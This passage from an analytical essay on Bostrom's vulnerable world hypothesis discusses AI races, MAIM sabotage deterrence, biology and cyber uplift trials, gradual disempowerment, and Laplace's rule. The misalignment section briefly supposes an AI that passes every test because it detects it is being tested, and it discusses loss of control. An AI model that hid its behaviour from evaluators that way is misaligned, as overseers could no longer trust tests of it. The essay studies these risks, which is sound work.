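Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it slightly when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team.

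Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when no team knows anything about anyone's capability. Real AI companies publish their test results and follow one another closely, which the finding suggests makes their race more dangerous. But the finding applies only to information about capability. If rivals could check one another's precautions, they might be able to agree on more of them, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach.

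The percentages depend on μ and *e*, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes that only the first AI matters and that a given cut in safety always gives the same advantage. The model is a good reason to take the incentive seriously, but we can't infer from it whether a real race would make devastation extremely likely.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to be tempted by an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. They believe that starting one at full speed would lead to a loss of control by default, and that a government afraid of falling behind might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more. That is over 30,000 times the limit of three in a million that, they report, Arthur Compton set for the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

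### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can restrain one another without a treaty. If a state's AI project gets out of control, it endangers every other state. If the project succeeds and stays under control, its owner may be able to dominate the others. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, and a state that expects this has less reason to attempt it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

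The proposed sabotage would escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what a project is doing. Insiders or hackers might then quietly spoil its training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that isn't enough, a rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think burying a data centre would protect it poorly and make construction take three to five times as long.

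*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a state can wait for a nuclear attack before it retaliates, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds. It must therefore judge when a rival has gone too far, with the same danger of false alarms as in the first-strike game. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. They also want governments to agree on what each level of sabotage means and to put large data centres far from cities.

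Sabotage would also have to keep working. If it had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each dangerous project, and states attempted ten, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades and hope states would use the time to develop better ways to verify agreements.

MAIM might well delay the most reckless AI projects, but expecting it to work reliably seems too optimistic, because the threats could fail or start a war. If it did work reliably, the AI race would not be a Type-2a vulnerability, since states would avoid devastation by default, without any global authority.

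### Laboratories that want to slow down together

Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that voluntary pauses would work, because militaries want the same capabilities that would trigger a pause. In late 2026, however, some of the leading companies began to ask for slower AI development.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, and he warned of a commercial "race to the bottom". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

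In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He added that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He also proposed principles for legislation, including outside audits and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves (Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). On the same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

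These statements fit Type-2a, because if companies would prefer a slower race but won't slow down much on their own, the problem is coordination. But a leading company also has a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't think the industry should police itself. Agreements among competitors may also break competition law, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". The six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than the essays, because it gives up a sizeable part of a lead that is only a few months long.

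### Misalignment that careful developers miss

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A disaster from misalignment would be Type-0 only if developers who trusted one another and took ordinary care still missed the problem. For example, a system might behave well in every test because it detected that it was being tested.

Bostrom defines a Type-0 vulnerability as involving a "hidden" risk, which makes the label awkward for AI. The inhabitants of Nielsen's magnesium planet had no reason to suspect fire, but people have warned about AI for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, have all called runaway self-improvement a credible risk that could lead to human extinction. Amodei, whose company builds AI, lists loss of control among the technology's serious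 risks.

Some warnings about AI risk may have increased the danger. According to Nielsen, they seem to have inspired several "very power-oriented people" to start what became the leading AI companies.

The size of the risk, or a particular flaw, can remain hidden, as the role of lithium-7 did before the Castle Bravo test. An AI disaster could still be Type-0 if developers trusted a safety argument that turned out to be wrong and would have gone ahead even without rivals.

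More testing may not fully solve this. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can run repeated large-scale tests of the later stages of an intelligence recursion without risking the disaster itself. If they are right, even a patient, united world might fail on its first attempt.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the risk of disaster from building AI isn't fixed but depends heavily on how carefully people train, inspect and restrict their systems. On that view, the ball's colour depends on how people make it, and the main danger is that competition will make them careless. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it. Care surely matters, but that doesn't settle whether any feasible amount of it is enough.

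Some scholars doubt the whole argument. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable number of the papers linked loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness, but criticism of that link doesn't apply to arguments about misalignment that require neither. The reviewers also collected their papers in September 2024, before the AI systems of the last two years were released. Still, the review is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

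### Help for attackers: biology

AI could make a Type-1 attack possible for more people, more likely to succeed, and more destructive. The most direct evidence so far comes from trials that give some beginners an AI model and others only the internet.

AI models clearly help with written work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a small trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for those who didn't. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

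The effect in a real laboratory was much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research group Active Site, describes a randomized trial between June and August 2025 in which 153 beginners attempted a series of tasks that together resembled constructing a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. About nine people completed it in total, so the difference means very little.

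The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. On the task with the largest gap, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, a difference that could still be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered them, to 2.62.

These results fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that practical skill is a bigger obstacle than information. They also suggest that written tests are a poor measure of how much closer a beginner is to making a weapon.

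A 1.4-fold increase in expected successful attacks would matter, but not enormously. It would raise the chance of devastation by at most about 5 percentage points if the number of successes needed is equally likely to fall in each of three tenfold ranges, as assumed in the argument about halving the apocalyptic residual. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and people now have much stronger ones. It also tested beginners, so it provides little evidence about how much AI would help someone who already had laboratory training.

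### Help for attackers: computers

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its ability to attack computers. Selected organizations received access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software first. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

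The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. The agency thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

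AI seems to have increased the number of cyberattacks more than the damage each can do. A single cyberattack is very unlikely to kill a billion people, so the economic part of Bostrom's threshold is more relevant. To meet it, attackers would have to disrupt power, payments or transport badly enough to halve world output for more than a decade, while defenders repaired the damage and improved their systems. Nothing in the British account comes close to that. AI for cyberattacks currently looks like a gray ball, though a bad one.

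### Openly released models

A developer can restrict a model that runs on its own computers, monitor how people use it, and withdraw it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse, and nobody can recall the copies.

An open release is therefore much like publishing a dangerous method, and the unilateralist's curse applies to both. But most open models are useful to many people, including researchers who work on defences. An open model would count as a Type-1 vulnerability only if it enabled something like "moderately easy bio-doom" and made success likely enough that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly cause devastation. The laboratory trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 were far from that.

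The time between a capability's first appearance and its open release also matters. Amodei puts American companies no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers in most cases, and Chinese developers publish many of the best open models. If an open model with a dangerous ability appeared nine months after the first closed one, and a defence took 18 months from the closed model's appearance, the world would be exposed for nine months. In the earlier example where 100 million people could each try to kill 1.2 billion, with one success expected a year, the chance of devastation during that time would be about 53 per cent. A defence that took only eight months would be ready before the open model appeared, so this danger would not arise.

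### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of civilization without a sudden takeover. In the paper's view, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does most of this work, the people in charge will have less reason to care what everyone else wants.

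Each step may make sense for the person who takes it. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and faster AI can undercut one that doesn't. Investors prefer businesses whose AI workers can be copied, and young people have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do. Employers must pay taxes and follow labour laws when they hire people, but few such rules apply to AI workers. Companies that profit from these changes can use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the changes harder to reverse.

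This is a Type-2b problem, because ordinary incentives lead many people to do slightly harmful things. Even AI systems that do exactly what their owners want could cause it. Countries would find it difficult to agree on restraints, because a large country may gain little by restraining its own companies if that makes it poorer or weaker than its rivals.

It is less clear whether the result would be civilizational devastation. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60 per cent to 6 per cent. Total wages stay the same, and nobody needs to starve. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, since people have lost influence but not wealth. It may not meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation, because nobody has died and GDP has risen. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many can't afford necessities,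 which could easily pass the threshold.

Bostrom allows for other events "at least as bad as" the death of 15 per cent of humanity, and a permanent loss of control might qualify. Whether it does depends on the value of human self-government, which a death toll doesn't measure. A permanent loss of control fits x-VWH better, because that version explicitly includes the permanent ruin of humanity's potential.

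Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone does not disempower people. People may keep the power to overrule AI systems, replace them or change the laws that govern them. People may also own shares in AI companies or vote for the government to distribute the profits. Kulveit and colleagues think the same pressures would weaken these protections, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their argument is mostly theoretical so far. They note that labour's share of American income has been remarkably stable for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would be an important warning.

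### Where AI strains the scheme

The typology assumes that people decide what to do with a technology. An AI system that makes and carries out its own plans is closer to an actor than a tool, and its goals may fall outside the "recognizably human" range of motives in Bostrom's default condition. It could behave like a member of the apocalyptic residual, or like a state that wants more resources.

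AI systems also differ from people in that they can be copied. The 10,000 specialists in the earlier example, who decide independently, pose a 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack. If 10,000 identical copies of an AI system share one flaw and face the same circumstances, the chance may be only one in a million, but all 10,000 would then act at once. Real copies would work in different circumstances, so the risk would fall somewhere between these two cases. The Type-1 arithmetic treats attackers as independent, so it would overstate the chance of an attack by such copies and understate how many would act together.

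The simplest way to place an AI disaster in the typology is by the human decision that made it possible. A rogue system that a terrorist released would be Type-1, and one that a company launched too early to beat a rival would be Type-2a. This method also keeps attention on the people whom laws and agreements can influence. It would stop working if AI systems became so independent that no human decision could still prevent the harm.

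AI also speeds up other inventions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, as a way to accelerate all future military innovation. It might find ways to locate submarines and mobile missiles, or to shoot down the missiles that survive a first strike, and so create a Type-2a vulnerability even if it were aligned. If a year of research at today's pace has a 1 per cent chance of drawing a black ball from the urn, a tenfold speed-up raises the chance to almost 10 per cent a year. Protective inventions would come faster too, but governments would probably not negotiate treaties ten times as fast.

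Finally, AI changes how well people can defend themselves. It can find software flaws before attackers do, help verify treaties, and make it much cheaper to watch whole populations. AI may therefore change the semi-anarchic default condition while creating new dangers.

Although AI is involved in so many of these cases, Nielsen considers it a mistake to treat the vulnerable world hypothesis as an argument about superintelligence. He would examine the hypothesis on its own merits first, then its relation to superintelligence. He is right that the two questions can be separated, since nobody needs AI to set off "easy nukes". An AI system that obeyed its users perfectly would remove the danger of misalignment, but it would also obey a user who wanted to make a virus or a government that wanted a safe first strike.

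## Judging how likely a black ball is

Nobody has drawn a black ball yet. How strongly this suggests that the urn contains none depends mostly on what one assumed before looking at the record.

### Counting safe draws

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the balls in a very large urn are black, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start. The chance of *n* safe draws in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p*. In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* safe draws averages 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that *m* more draws will be safe after *n* safe ones. The chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws is therefore

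*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

A form of the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, gives the chance of drawing a black ball after a run of safe draws. Under this rule, after 100 safe draws, the chance that the next 100 include a black ball is 100/201, or about 50 per cent.

The figure is alarming but is weak evidence, partly because nobody knows what counts as a draw. If each of the roughly 10,000 years since farming began is one draw, the chance for the next century is 1 per cent. If only the years since 1750 count, the chance is about 27 per cent. If the number of draws each year is proportional to economic output, and output grows by 2 per cent a year, the next century will contain roughly ten times as many draws as all the years since 1750, and the chance is about 90 per cent.

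The starting assumption is a bigger problem. It gives even odds that more than half of all possible inventions are ruinous, which is absurd, and no chance that none are. However long the safe record, the formula's probability of a black ball approaches 100 per cent as *m* grows. Since the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) sets no deadline for drawing one, Laplace's rule assumes that the urn contains a black ball, which is what we wanted to find out.

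*More lessons from the six box toy experiment* (2017) shows how much the estimated chance of drawing a bad ball changes if an urn with none is a real possibility. Six boxes hold five balls each, with zero to five bad ones. Someone picks a box at random and draws 100 times, putting the ball back each time, without seeing a bad one. The chance that the next ball is bad is about 4 in 100 billion, whereas Laplace's rule would make it 1 in 102. The chance is so low because even the second-safest box has one bad ball in five. Black balls might be far rarer than that.

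The table compares three starting assumptions, all after 100 safe draws. Under the assumption in the last row, the fraction of black balls, if there are any, is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one in a million and one.

| Assumption before drawing | Chance of a black ball in the next 100 draws | Chance that the urn contains any |
|---|---|---|
| Every fraction equally likely | 50 per cent | 100 per cent |
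| Half the belief on no black balls, the rest spread evenly over every fraction | 0.5 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Half the belief on no black balls, the rest spread evenly over tenfold ranges | 3 per cent | 38 per cent |

The last assumption seems the most sensible, because ruinous inventions are probably rare if they exist. On that assumption, 100 safe draws lower the chance that the urn contains a black ball from 50 to only 38 per cent.

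*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes a similar point about using the Moon's survival to judge the risk from particle colliders. If a collider were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 of them on the Moon, and the Moon could not have survived. But if the collider had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving, on the most cautious calculations. Likewise, 100 safe draws practically rule out an urn in which one ball in ten is black, but they would happen 37 per cent of the time if one ball in 100 were black.

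### Linked and stronger inventions

Laplace's rule also treats draws as independent. Bostrom suggests picturing strings or elastic bands between some balls, so that pulling out one drags others along. He also thinks the urn must be shaped like a tube, since some technologies have to come before others, and no society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes.

Links between inventions have little effect on the estimate. If 100 past inventions amount to ten independent groups, and the next 100 do too, the chance of a black ball among the next 100 is 10/21, or 48 per cent, almost the same as if all the inventions were independent. The order of discovery matters much more, because early inventions may be a poor guide to later ones.

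Suppose the first ball has a one-in-a-million chance of being black, and this chance doubles every ten draws. A civilization would then have about a 99 per cent chance of drawing 100 balls safely, but even with that perfect record, it would almost certainly draw a black ball in the next 100.

Danger does not necessarily grow like this. Protective inventions improve too, and nobody has shown a steady rise in the damage that small groups can do. But the most destructive weapons have become much more powerful. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, points out that in 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem without risking human extinction, but by 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence. He adds that humans, a slow-moving species, discovered all the threats we know of, and that advanced AI might find new ones ten or a hundred times faster.

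### When nobody is left to count

If a black ball had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) studied this effect in *Anthropic Shadow*, mainly for natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They considered a catastrophe with a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and assumed that humanity would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it.

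Out of 200 planets like this, 100 would escape the catastrophe, and people would survive on ten of the other 100. Of the 110 planets that still have people, only ten, or about 9 per cent, have a catastrophe in their past. People who estimated the risk from their own history would therefore put it 5.5 times too low on average. The error grows as the chance of surviving falls. If nobody can survive, every planet that still has people has no catastrophe in its past, however large the risk was.

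In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas says he thinks this reasoning leaves out half the evidence. A researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing from finding that none of them had a fatal heart attack before 100. But if the researcher had picked them at random when they were young, and they had all reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

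Thomas argues that our own survival is also evidence about the rate of catastrophes. Survivors see fewer catastrophes than the real rate would suggest, but long survival is more likely if the rate is low. He calculates that these two effects cancel, so the historical record is a reasonable guide to the rate.

The disagreement over whether survival counts as evidence can make a big difference. Suppose it is equally likely that an urn contains no lethal balls or that one ball in 50 would kill everyone, and we have drawn 100 balls safely. The dangerous urn would give us a 13 per cent chance of doing so. Counting our survival as evidence lowers the probability that we have the dangerous urn from 50 to 12 per cent; otherwise it stays at 50.

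*A Pin and a Balloon* defends the older view. It argues that the Earth's atmosphere may have stayed habitable for billions of years by chance, so fairly small human actions might tip it into a "moist greenhouse" with an average temperature of 65 °C. It tries to answer an objection based on the self-indication assumption, the principle that people should favour theories on which more observers exist, which would also make survival count as evidence. Philosophers haven't settled the matter, but Thomas's case seems stronger, because a long safe record is less likely in a dangerous world.

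For VWH itself, the dispute matters less. An event at Bostrom's threshold would kill 15 per cent of humanity and leave nearly seven billion people who remembered it. If the catastrophe on the 200 planets killed only 15 per cent of the people on each, the average person would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 1.09 instead of 5.5. So the fact that no such disaster has happened yet is fairly ordinary evidence about the risk. Observer selection is a serious problem mainly for x-VWH and for black balls that would leave no survivors.

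Other planets would give a sample without this bias. In a 1978 passage that Nielsen quotes, Carl Sagan discussed the argument that humanity sees no sign of other civilizations because they all destroy themselves, and called such despair "quite premature". Humanity may instead be among the first civilizations. The silence is also poor evidence for VWH, because a civilization that lost 15 per cent of its people could rebuild and go on sending signals.

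### Friendly worlds and recipes for ruin

Nielsen proposed the Friendly World Hypothesis (FWH) as a rival to VWH. One rough version is that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if they stay in the semi-anarchic default condition.

Nielsen deliberately did not define it as the negation of VWH. VWH is false if devastation never becomes "extremely likely", so it could be false even if a technology brought a 60 per cent chance of devastation, and such a world would not be friendly. He prefers two positions that are each interesting, with a continuum between them. By 2026 he thought it better to ask *how* vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes as technology and institutions change.

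As worded, the two hypotheses can also both be true, because FWH is about civilization being "extinguished" and VWH requires only devastation.

Nielsen thinks much of the disagreement depends on whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning cheap, simple instructions for something immensely destructive that governments could hardly control. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes technologies that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. He wrote that nobody yet knew of such a recipe, but he considered engineered viruses and mirror bacteria plausible candidates. A year later, he said he thought it "very likely" that advanced AI would discover such recipes.

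The 2025 essay equates the vulnerable world hypothesis with the existence of a recipe for ruin, which is too narrow. A recipe for ruin is close to a Type-1 vulnerability with a higher death toll. To refute the hypothesis, someone who proved that no such recipe exists would still have to rule out a safe first strike and "worse global warming", neither of which has to be cheap or easy for an individual.

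Nielsen expected people to say either that such recipes exist or that they don't. He also found a third group, who would rather not discuss the question and so accept by default that the world is friendly. He noticed that people's intuitions depend on their training. Physicists, chemists and biologists have seen simple rules produce astonishing results, such as superfluidity and nuclear chain reactions, while economists may not have. This might explain why well-informed people disagree, but it doesn't show whose intuitions are more reliable.

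Expertise can also mislead. Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well. He said the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives." His doubt was understandable, because it takes a lot of physics to see why bringing two pieces of metal together quickly can destroy a city.

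Nielsen's planet of magnesium sand is an extreme case of the same problem. Its inhabitants could learn that their world is flammable only by studying chemistry, and by then they could easily start the fire. Nielsen admits that he has done only a few basic checks, on how magnesium oxidizes and how it burns in carbon dioxide, and hasn't done the detailed calculations. The argument doesn't depend much on the chemistry, though, as long as some planet could be like this.

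After 10,000 safe years, these inhabitants could use Laplace's rule to calculate a 1 per cent chance of ruin in the next century, even if a chemist were about to light the first spark. Their failure to imagine a disaster would be no evidence of safety, because people on a harmless planet would fail to imagine one too. This is a good reply to anyone who feels safe because they can't think of a black ball, but it is not evidence that Earth has one, since we would be equally ignorant on either kind of planet.

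### A claim that nobody can test in the usual way

VWH covers every technology that people might ever reach, so surviving past inventions cannot refute it while there is more to invent. Experience could refute it only if a civilization reached the end of technological development without leaving the default condition or being devastated. If the world leaves the default condition first, this test cannot take place.

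A disaster would not quite prove the vulnerable world hypothesis either. As Nielsen notes, somebody could refute FWH by inventing a cheap technology that wiped everyone out, but that wouldn't show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. It might have had only a one-in-ten chance of happening. The same uncertainty remains about the Cold War, which may have ended peacefully because of wise leaders or because of luck.

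It is therefore fair to complain that VWH is unfalsifiable in practice. If its supporters treated every safe decade as irrelevant and every near miss as confirmation, the complaint would be decisive. But VWH can still become more or less plausible, because many of the claims that support it are testable. Scientists can find out how hard a virus is to make, how quickly factories can produce a vaccine, or whether sensors can find submarines. Biologists recognized the danger of mirror bacteria before anyone had made any. If someone identified a black ball in the same way and found no possible defence, that would be strong evidence for VWH even without a disaster.

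Some of the evidence is indirect. Fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics all depend on processes that people probably could not have predicted, which Nielsen takes as a reason for caution. Bostrom mentions species that may have died out because of their own adaptations, such as plants that switched to fertilizing themselves. If an adaptation counts as an invention, these extinctions are the nearest known examples of a black ball. The comparison is weak, because evolution can't foresee a danger and change course.

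Nielsen grants that for every technology like asbestos or leaded petrol, existing institutions have largely overcome the early problems of thousands of others. This is good reason to expect people to handle most new inventions, but it is weaker evidence that they will handle all of them, especially one that does its damage before anyone can respond.

### What a low probability justifies

Bostrom calls surveillance necessary in particular scenarios, such as one where a single malicious act could start a pandemic that kills billions. Some readers take him to mean that even a small chance of VWH being true would require watching everyone on Earth, but a commenter on the forum essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* pointed out that he doesn't say this. The general reason for stronger institutions becomes weaker as VWH becomes less probable.

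Suppose someone gives VWH a 5 per cent chance of being true. At Bostrom's minimum of 1.2 billion deaths, that is 60 million expected deaths. Losing half of world output for ten years would cost five years' output, so a 5 per cent chance of that loss has an expected cost of a quarter of a year's output. A measure that removed a tenth of this risk would be worth up to 2.5 per cent of one year's output, or trillions of dollars, before any discount for a disaster that may be far off.

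But a drastic remedy can be dangerous too. If it removed the whole 5 per cent risk but brought a 5 per cent chance of something equally bad, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny, it would gain nothing. If VWH had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the same remedy might seem worthwhile. Better safety reviews and disease monitoring carry much less risk, so they can be worth funding even if VWH is probably false.

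## Whether dangerous inventions can be avoided: the objection from technological determinism

Counting safe draws from the urn makes sense only if people draw blindly, but inventors choose what to work on, and governments and companies choose what to fund. Some critics therefore accuse Bostrom of technological determinism, the view that technologies develop by their own logic, largely regardless of what people choose. If people do have a choice, the critics say, he has replaced the political question of what to build with the question of how to police what somebody has already built.

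### Two versions of the complaint

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, accuse a school of research on human extinction, which they trace to Bostrom's early papers, of technological determinism. They ask why, if most of the danger comes from new technologies, its researchers so rarely ask how to stop them. They think the school treats dangerous inventions rather like asteroids, as threats from outside society, and so neglects the political and economic reasons people build them.

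As evidence, they cite Bostrom's 2009 "technological completion conjecture". The conjecture is that people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that technology can provide, unless technological development ceases. They also object to his claim that ending technological development would itself be a catastrophe. That claim depends on his values, because he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, even if it meant a billion years of fair and comfortable life without major new technology. People who disagree will consider stopping less terrible, but it would still be just as hard to do.

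Cremer and Kemp suspect that some of this determinism is wishful thinking. They noticed that the same researchers often supported stopping dangerous virus experiments but not AI, which is central to their hopes for the future. A simpler explanation is that AI makes far more money and is therefore harder to stop. Their suspicion is also less plausible now that many of the people who worry most about AI want to slow it down.

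A better objection is that militaries, big technology companies and powerful states develop many of the riskiest technologies and would also run any system of mass surveillance. Watching every citizen would then leave the main source of the danger unwatched. The objection is strong in Type-2a cases but weaker in Type-1 cases, where the danger comes from people outside those institutions.

Ćirković makes a narrower complaint, which he offers as an addition to Bostrom's work. He thinks Bostrom treats invention as essentially random. All three features of the semi-anarchic default condition (weak policing, weak global governance and diverse motives) matter only after something has been invented. But invention is itself semi-anarchic, because nobody directs it. Ćirković asks why anyone would wait for a dangerous invention to appear before regulating it.

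He compares Bostrom to a car owner who despairs of repairing his car because it has tens of thousands of parts. The owner needs a mechanic with a good understanding of what the parts do. He doesn't need to understand them all himself or have the manufacturer monitor every one. The comparison is a little too comforting, since nobody has the experience with civilizations destroyed by black balls that a mechanic has with broken cars.

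Ćirković also says that Bostrom mentions technology policy only once, which isn't quite right. Bostrom lists it first among his article's policy implications and discusses slowing dangerous research, but he gives far more attention to surveillance and global governance.

Ćirković also finds the phrase "if technological development continues" ambiguous, because development could continue along some branches and not others. Suppose the urn contains one black ball, and people keep inventing forever but never draw it, without any stronger policing or global governance. The loose version of the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH), that the urn contains a black ball, would be true, but the precise version would be false because nobody would ever attain the dangerous capabilities. Whether people can avoid a black ball therefore affects whether VWH is true as well as what to do about it.

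### Three things that determinism can mean

A determinist may believe that people will eventually build every feasible technology, that competition favours certain technologies whatever people want, or that the order and timing of inventions are fixed. These claims are easy to confuse but have very different consequences.

The claim that people will *eventually* build everything is hard to refute, because only permanent restraint would disprove it. A worldwide ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has a 63 per cent chance of failing within a century, and is practically certain to fail within a thousand years. The vulnerable world hypothesis has no deadline either. But a ban needs to last only until somebody develops a defence. If that takes 50 years, the same ban has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting long enough. A ban can therefore be well worth having even if people eventually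 build everything.

The claim about competition is more plausible. Cremer and Kemp call it a more sophisticated view and take it from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who calls it "military-economic adaptationism". Countries that adopt technologies which make them richer or stronger outgrow or defeat those that don't, so somebody will almost certainly build anything that gives a large strategic advantage. If two countries start with equal economies, and one refuses a technology and grows by 2 per cent a year while the other accepts it and grows by 3 per cent, the second economy will be more than 2.6 times as large as the first after a century.

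Cremer and Kemp reply that history is less orderly than technological determinism implies. People used glass and steam engines in ceremonies for centuries before putting them to practical use. In the early industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than steam engines, but factory owners adopted steam because they could put the engines in towns, where many people were desperate for work. The steam example seems to support determinism, since the owners chose what made them more money. But it also suggests that politics can change what competition rewards, since steam would have had less of an advantage if town workers had been less desperate.

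Competition would favour some kinds of black ball much more than others. "Easy nukes" would give no government an advantage, because they would arm its enemies at home as well as abroad. Someone would probably discover them by accident or as a by-product of something useful, such as a tool that makes both medicines and viruses easier to design. But a technology that permits a safe first strike offers an advantage that states compete for. The claim about competition is therefore most worrying for Type-2a vulnerabilities.

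Of the determinist claims, only the claim that the order and timing of inventions are fixed would make all restraint pointless, and it is the least plausible. The best evidence for it is that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. This shows that losing one inventor may hardly matter, but it doesn't show that cutting a whole field's funding would matter just as little. Astronauts last walked on the Moon in 1972, and nobody returned for more than 50 years, mainly because governments stopped paying for Moon landings.

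### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom says what will happen if technological development continues, not that it must continue. He also argues that trying to steer research makes sense even to a determinist. If people are bound to build every technology, it can still matter a great deal whether they build a defence before the weapon, and what sort of society they live in when they build the weapon.

Bostrom responds to the scientist who says "if I don't develop it, somebody else will". If her work made no difference to when the discovery happened, it would be a waste of time and money, and she should stop for that reason. If it does make a difference, even one month could be important. Suppose a new technology carries a 1 per cent chance of devastation each month until a defence is ready. Delaying the technology by a month, while work on the defence continues, prevents about 12 million expected deaths,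 taking devastation to mean 1.2 billion deaths, Bostrom's threshold. The delay gains nothing if people can't work on the defence until they have the technology to study.

Differential technological development is the strategy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Cremer and Kemp say that nobody has explained why it would be more feasible than a ban. It seems to require fine adjustments to many connected technologies worldwide, and somebody would have to know years in advance which ones will be dangerous. They are right about slowing dangerous technologies, which fails for the same reasons as a ban if some countries refuse to join in. But one willing government or rich donor can speed up a protective technology alone.

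Bostrom admits that differential development makes no sense with the original urn, where the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. He therefore changes the metaphor so that the balls differ in texture, which is correlated with colour and gives people a clue before they pull a ball out. Some balls are also tied together, and a crowd of scuffling prospectors reach into the urn at once, hoping for "gold and glory, and citations".

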